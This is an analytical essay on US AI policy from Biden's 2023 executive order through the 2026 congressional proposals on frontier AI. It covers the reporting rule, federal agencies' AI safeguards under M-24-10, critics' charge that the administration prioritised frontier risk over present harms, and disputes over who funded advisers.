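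The institute was also limited by its budget. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, while Britain had started its own effort with £100 million. A single training run at the order's reporting threshold would have cost a developer at least about $28 million in computing. The institute did not need to train such models to test them, but it had to compete with the companies for people who knew how to test them.

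When Biden signed the order, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho warned in Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* that agencies might struggle to carry it out without enough technical staff. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, and Ho had found that agencies verifiably carried out less than half of what earlier executive orders on AI required.

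### What happened to the reporting rule

Section 4.2 of the executive order was meant to make reporting compulsory, since the companies' earlier promises were voluntary. Neil Serebryany, who ran the AI security company CalypsoAI, said in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) that the order was the first on AI with an actual legal requirement, and that the government could sue companies that did not comply. But a company could comply just by reporting. If its tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, officials could ask more questions, alert other agencies and urge the company to wait, but they would have needed a separate legal power to forbid the release.

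Regular reporting never began. The Commerce Department sent developers an initial survey early in 2024 and published its proposed rule for quarterly reports on 11 September, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. The public had until 11 October to comment. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order.

The companies' promises, which had no legal force, therefore outlasted the reporting duty, which had some.

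### The administration's replies

Biden and his officials acknowledged that promises and orders were not enough. At the signing, Biden called the order "bold action" but said "we still need Congress to act", and Vice President Kamala Harris described the administration's work with the companies as an effort to set "a minimum baseline of responsible AI practices", according to the White House transcript. Two days later, Harris came very close to Tegmark's first premise when she said in a London speech that history had shown that some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' well-being when governments do not regulate them.

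Biden's allies in Congress also saw a need for legislation. In reactions collected by the White House (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress must put the executive order's standards into law, and Representative Suzan DelBene said "executive action can only take us so far".

This reply is good on the limits of presidential power. Biden could not create a licensing agency by himself, and Republicans were soon arguing that he lacked the authority even to demand reports. The reply is weaker on what he asked Congress to do. In the speech, he specifically called for bills to protect children's privacy, ban advertising targeted at children and limit the collection of personal data. He did not ask for compulsory testing of powerful models, though he was due to discuss AI legislation with Senate leaders the next day.

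Voluntary promises may also have made a law less likely. In 2023, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* suggested that the promises might "perhaps forestall regulation", because Congress would feel less urgency if companies were already behaving well. This is plausible but hard to test, since Congress has also been slow to regulate technology companies that made no such promises.

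Ben Buchanan offered a different defense in his 2025 interview with Ezra Klein, saying the team had been "building a foundation" for a technology that would not arrive during its time in office. It had created bodies such as the AI Safety Institute so that its successors, from either party, could decide how much to regulate.

Klein found this frustrating. If officials believed that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, he could not see why almost everything they had done was voluntary, or why nobody could quite explain what should happen next. Buchanan answered that a government should understand a problem before it acts. He thought it was consistent to expect powerful AI soon without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028.

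Buchanan's answer reasonably explains the lack of detailed rules, which nobody could have written well in 2023. It does less to explain why the government had no emergency power to stop a release, since that would not have required a detailed plan. Relying on an executive order also made the policy easy to reverse, as Scientific American warned in 2023, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order.

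Some of the foundation lasted. In late 2025 Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the administration had hired probably more than a thousand people across the agencies in 2023 and 2024 to build the government's capacity on AI. Trump's Commerce Department kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### Federal legislation by December 2026

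Policy under Trump has also relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic, which had signed the 2023 pledges, proposed that Congress require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. As the argument about competition would predict, a company that already does most of this stands to gain from a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

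Congress became more active on AI but passed nothing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to Trump's opposition to regulation. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). His proposal is closer to what the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023 than anything Biden did.

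*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
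| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go the furthest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and it would let CAISI, the successor to Biden's institute, require limits on how fast a company's models gain new abilities. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

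Hashim and colleagues thought its biggest problem was how long it would take. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Congress had not yet passed any of the three proposals.

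## The charge that policy leaned too far toward frontier risk

AI-ethics scholars shared the safety advocates' low opinion of unenforced promises, but they also thought Biden's policy was aimed at the wrong dangers. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems already in use are harming people. Algorithms have wrongly cut off benefits, for example, and police have arrested the wrong person after relying on face recognition.
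2. Officials have limited time and staff, so work on one danger leaves less for the others.
3. Biden used his main legal power over AI companies against frontier risk and dealt with discrimination largely through guidance.
4. He therefore gave more legal force to harms that might happen than to harms that already had, which was the wrong way round.

The administration never disputed the first step. Its 2022 Blueprint was almost entirely about such harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the White House science office for 15 months, worked on it, according to Hendrix in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

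The second step is true, since agencies were short of people, but it matters less than it seems to because staff could not easily move between the two kinds of work. A Labor Department lawyer who writes guidance on hiring would not otherwise be testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The competition for the president's attention, or for time in Congress, was more real.

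The conclusion also needs an assumption that the four steps leave out. A danger that has not yet happened may still deserve the stronger rule if it could kill a great many people, or if no existing law covers it. Discrimination in housing, lending and hiring was already illegal, whether or not an algorithm made the decision, so guidance on it had enforceable statutes behind it. The section 4.2 reporting duty filled a gap, because no existing law required a developer to tell the government that its model was good at finding software flaws. Critics can reasonably reply that a tenant rejected by an algorithm often doesn't know it exists and is unlikely to sue over it, so a duty to disclose would have helped her too.

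### What ethics scholars said about the measures

Soon after the White House published the companies' promises in July 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew (2023) that the approach didn't sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She blamed an "AI hype train" of people who believe that language models are a step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that humanity needs protection from it. Bender guessed that Nvidia and IBM, which both signed in September, were missing from the July list partly because they played "that game" less.

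In their podcast episode *The White House And Big Tech Dance The Self-Regulation Tango*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna (2023) objected that the companies' promises covered "only some large language models, and only some, over-hyped kinds of harms". They were right that only some models were covered, since the scope clause excluded GPT-4 and anything weaker. But their objection about harms was only partly right, because the companies promised to test for bias and discrimination as well as self-replication.

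The same camp was much warmer about the October executive order. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, commended Biden for including labor, civil rights, privacy and competition. According to the AI Now Institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*, she thought the order showed that nobody can handle AI's future risks without addressing its current ones. She worried about enforcement because companies were trying to set "a self-regulatory tone".

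Civil-rights and consumer groups reacted similarly. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, called the order "a real step forward" but said it must not be the only one, in Newsio's *Biden's AI order didn't go far enough to address fairness* (2023). *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023) applauded the White House for heeding the two lawmakers' request to include principles from the Blueprint. In the Open Markets Institute's *Statement on the Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Barry Lynn called the order "enormously important", partly because it showed how much authority the government already had.

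In Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), the group's director, Nicole Gill, praised the order's safety standards, its efforts against discrimination and its "premarket testing requirements". That phrase was too generous, since companies had to report test results but did not have to pass any tests. Two months earlier, Accountable Tech had published a framework with AI Now and the privacy group EPIC that would require companies to prove their systems were not harmful. Tegmark also wanted companies to bear the burden of proof. The ethics and safety camps seem to have disagreed more about which harms to address first than about how to regulate companies.

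The charge of misplaced priorities fits the July promises better than the order. Most of these critics doubted that the order's provisions on present harms would have much effect, but they did not object to its choice of subjects.

### The order's provisions on present harms

The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives them good reason for doubt.

| Present harm | What the order provided | Who had to act |
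|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring by federal contractors | Guidance within a year | Labor Department |
| Biased screening of tenants | Guidance within 180 days | Housing department |
| Biased lending | Encouragement to consider making lenders check their models | Two independent regulators |
| Wrongly denied public benefits | A plan and guidance for states and localities | Health and agriculture departments |
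| Monitoring of workers | Best practices, and guidance that wage law still applies | Labor Department |
| Policing, bail and sentencing | A report with recommended safeguards within a year | Attorney General |
| Medical errors involving AI | A program to track errors and recommend remedies | Health department |

None of these provisions created a new duty for a private company, so the third step of the argument is sound. In a post reproduced by Wilkins (2023), the technology journalist Brian Merchant called the order "especially squishy on civil rights and policing" and doubted that guidance for landlords would curb discrimination. The order did even less for artists. A guest in Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023) wanted them to have consent, compensation, control and credit when companies train on their work. On copyright, the order asked for recommendations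 to the president after the Copyright Office finished a study that was still under way.

Biden could have tried stronger measures. The Center for American Progress' *The White House*, a chapter of a longer report on agencies' existing powers, points out that federal contractors employ one in five American workers, and that a procurement statute lets the president impose binding conditions on contractors if doing so promotes economy and efficiency. The center, a liberal think tank, wanted such conditions for the software contractors use to manage staff. It also wanted OMB to extend the federal agencies' safeguards to recipients of federal grants or loans.

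Using the procurement statute to set AI conditions for federal contractors was legally risky. Courts had already blocked two of Biden's uses of the statute, a vaccine-or-test mandate and a $15 minimum wage, though the center argued that the judges' reasons would not apply to AI. But section 4.2 was legally risky too. Biden relied on a contested reading of an old law to learn about frontier models but did not do the same to protect job applicants. This is probably the best evidence for the critics' view of his priorities, though it is not conclusive, because conditions on every federal contractor would have affected far more businesses than a reporting requirement for a few AI developers.

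### How M-24-10 worked

The administration's strictest rules on present harms were in M-24-10, the OMB memo on federal agencies' own use of AI. M-24-10 defined "rights-impacting" AI as a system whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. A second category covered safety. An appendix listed 14 purposes in each category that agencies had to presume were covered, from screening job applicants to controlling dams.

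Police face recognition shows what this meant in practice. Suppose the US Marshals Service wanted to identify a suspect by comparing a photograph with a database of faces. The appendix specifically included biometric identification in law enforcement. From 1 December 2024 the Marshals could use the system only if they

- wrote an assessment of its purpose, its expected benefit, its risks and the quality of its data;
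- tested it in realistic conditions and had an office that had not helped develop it review the results;
- checked whether it was less accurate for some demographic groups, and corrected disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias;
- trained the people operating it, including against trusting the machine too readily;
- monitored it, with a human review at least once a year.

Federal agencies had to stop using an AI system to make decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, but companies that built frontier models faced no comparable rule.

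Criminal suspects had fewer protections than other people whom federal AI systems might affect. Agencies normally had to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but during an active investigation they could delay notice, for example until shortly before trial. Someone misidentified by facial recognition software might therefore not learn about the match until after being charged. Agencies also did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely in a criminal investigation, which is sensible because suspects would not be expected to choose how police look for them. When agencies bought a facial recognition system, the memo encouraged but did not require them to check that its developer had collected the facial images lawfully.

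Agencies could avoid the requirements in several ways. They could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a listed use did not really affect rights. The officer could also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each decision to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed. These reporting rules are real checks, but the "unacceptable impediment" ground is broad, and the chief AI officer's job also included promoting AI and removing barriers to its use.

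M-24-10's biggest limit was that it did not apply to state or local police, even when federal money paid for their equipment. A footnote only encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when setting conditions for grants. Local police do most American policing and made the best-known mistakes. The memo would not have helped Robert Williams, for instance, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after face recognition software matched him to a shoplifter.

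Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, had made this complaint about the order itself. Wilkins reported that she called it "a positive step" but saw a "gaping hole" on police use of AI, naming predictive policing, pre-trial risk assessments and face recognition. In her own statement, Seeley George (2023) acknowledged that the order told agencies to take steps against existing harms, but thought it unclear whether anyone would be safer. Five months later, M-24-10 partly addressed the gap for federal police but not for other police forces. The order itself exempted agencies' civil and criminal enforcement powers from its instruction to prevent discrimination in federal programs.

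### National security

M-24-10 did not cover national security systems, and it exempted the intelligence agencies from its minimum practices entirely. The Defense Department had to follow those practices for its other systems but did not have to list its individual uses of AI. The order had called for a separate national security policy, which Biden issued as a memorandum in October 2024.

The framework published with that memorandum barred some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required risk assessments and testing similar to those in M-24-10, again with waivers. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that this fell far short because it left the security agencies largely to police themselves. The objection is strong because a person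 wrongly flagged as a threat by a secret system usually can't find out, let alone appeal, so outside oversight matters more for security agencies than for a benefits office. The framework was still better than having no common limits.

### The dispute over advisers' funding

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized an October 2023 Politico report that offered funding as an explanation for Washington's interest in frontier risk. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. One fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from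 OpenAI.

The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trained and placed such fellows, said its purpose was to give government more people who understand technology, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Lazzaro also noted that five big technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

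Many of the placements Politico described were in Congress, which did not write Biden's order, so they are poor evidence about his priorities. Politico's second report, in December, was more relevant. It said staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, had supplied "substantial" drafts for the order, particularly for section 4.

In a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz noted that Biden's executive order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to the Senate a month before Biden signed it. He also pointed out that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. According to the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), a RAND spokesperson described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played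 a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND exists to research important subjects and share the results.

RAND seems to have had real influence on section 4, which may help explain why that section was so much more exact than the ones on civil rights. But this doesn't show that the section was mistaken or that it displaced anything else, and other people influenced other parts of the order. According to Axios, Representative Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill on biased and harmful algorithms, helped lay the groundwork for the order's civil-rights language.

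Outside money did not go only to people worried about frontier risk. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes EPIC's April 2022 complaint that an initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was indirectly paying staff at the White House science office. That office published the Blueprint six months later.

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had raised both cases in an earlier letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, dated 1 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He noted that agencies had finished all the order's 180-day tasks after hiring only 150 people into AI roles, and asked who had done the work. He suspected that staff paid by outside organisations had done it, and concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from inside the government. His question about staffing was fair, but his conclusion went well beyond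 his evidence, which mixed up philanthropists' grants, officials' former jobs and the companies' own interests.

### Harris's reply

Kamala Harris gave the administration's fullest answer to the charge that it focused too much on frontier risk on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined Britain's AI safety summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity. She then described an old man losing his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman threatened with deepfake photographs by an abusive partner, and a young father wrongfully imprisoned because of biased face recognition. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked about the old man. She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats against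 individuals.

In *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London*, Jacobs and Markey (2023) welcomed this wider definition. It was a good answer to anyone who thought the White House had forgotten present harms, and Harris could also cite the draft of M-24-10, which OMB published the same day. She also announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

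Harris's description of both kinds of harm as existential shows that both are serious, but it doesn't settle which should get the stronger rule. An official with one legal power still has to decide where to use it. Her third example also exposed the weakness in the policy, because if local police had arrested the young father, neither the order nor M-24-10 would have placed any new limit on their use of face recognition.

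### Republican objections and the end of M-24-10

Republicans attacked the provisions that ethics scholars had found too weak. In the letter to Raimondo, Cruz called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" meant to justify government policing, and possibly censorship, of AI. In the letter to RAND, he called NIST's planned safety standards "woke" and quoted Harris's wide definition of AI risk as evidence that the administration wanted to control what Americans could see and share. The order gave no official the power to remove lawful speech, and the tests that section 4.2 singled out concerned weapons, software flaws and self-replication. Still, Cruz had noticed a real weakness in Harris's approach, because a definition broad enough to include misinformation made it easier for opponents to present even weapons testing as partisan.

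The minimum practices in M-24-10 had been compulsory for only about four months when Trump's OMB replaced the memo in April 2025. But they did take effect, unlike the rule that would have required frontier developers to report regularly.

The new memo merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI and gave agencies another year to comply. It still required testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal, but no longer specifically required agencies to look for disparities between demographic groups or offer an opt-out. Myers West, who had commended Biden's order, later said that Trump's AI Action Plan was "written by and for tech billionaires", according to the AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*.
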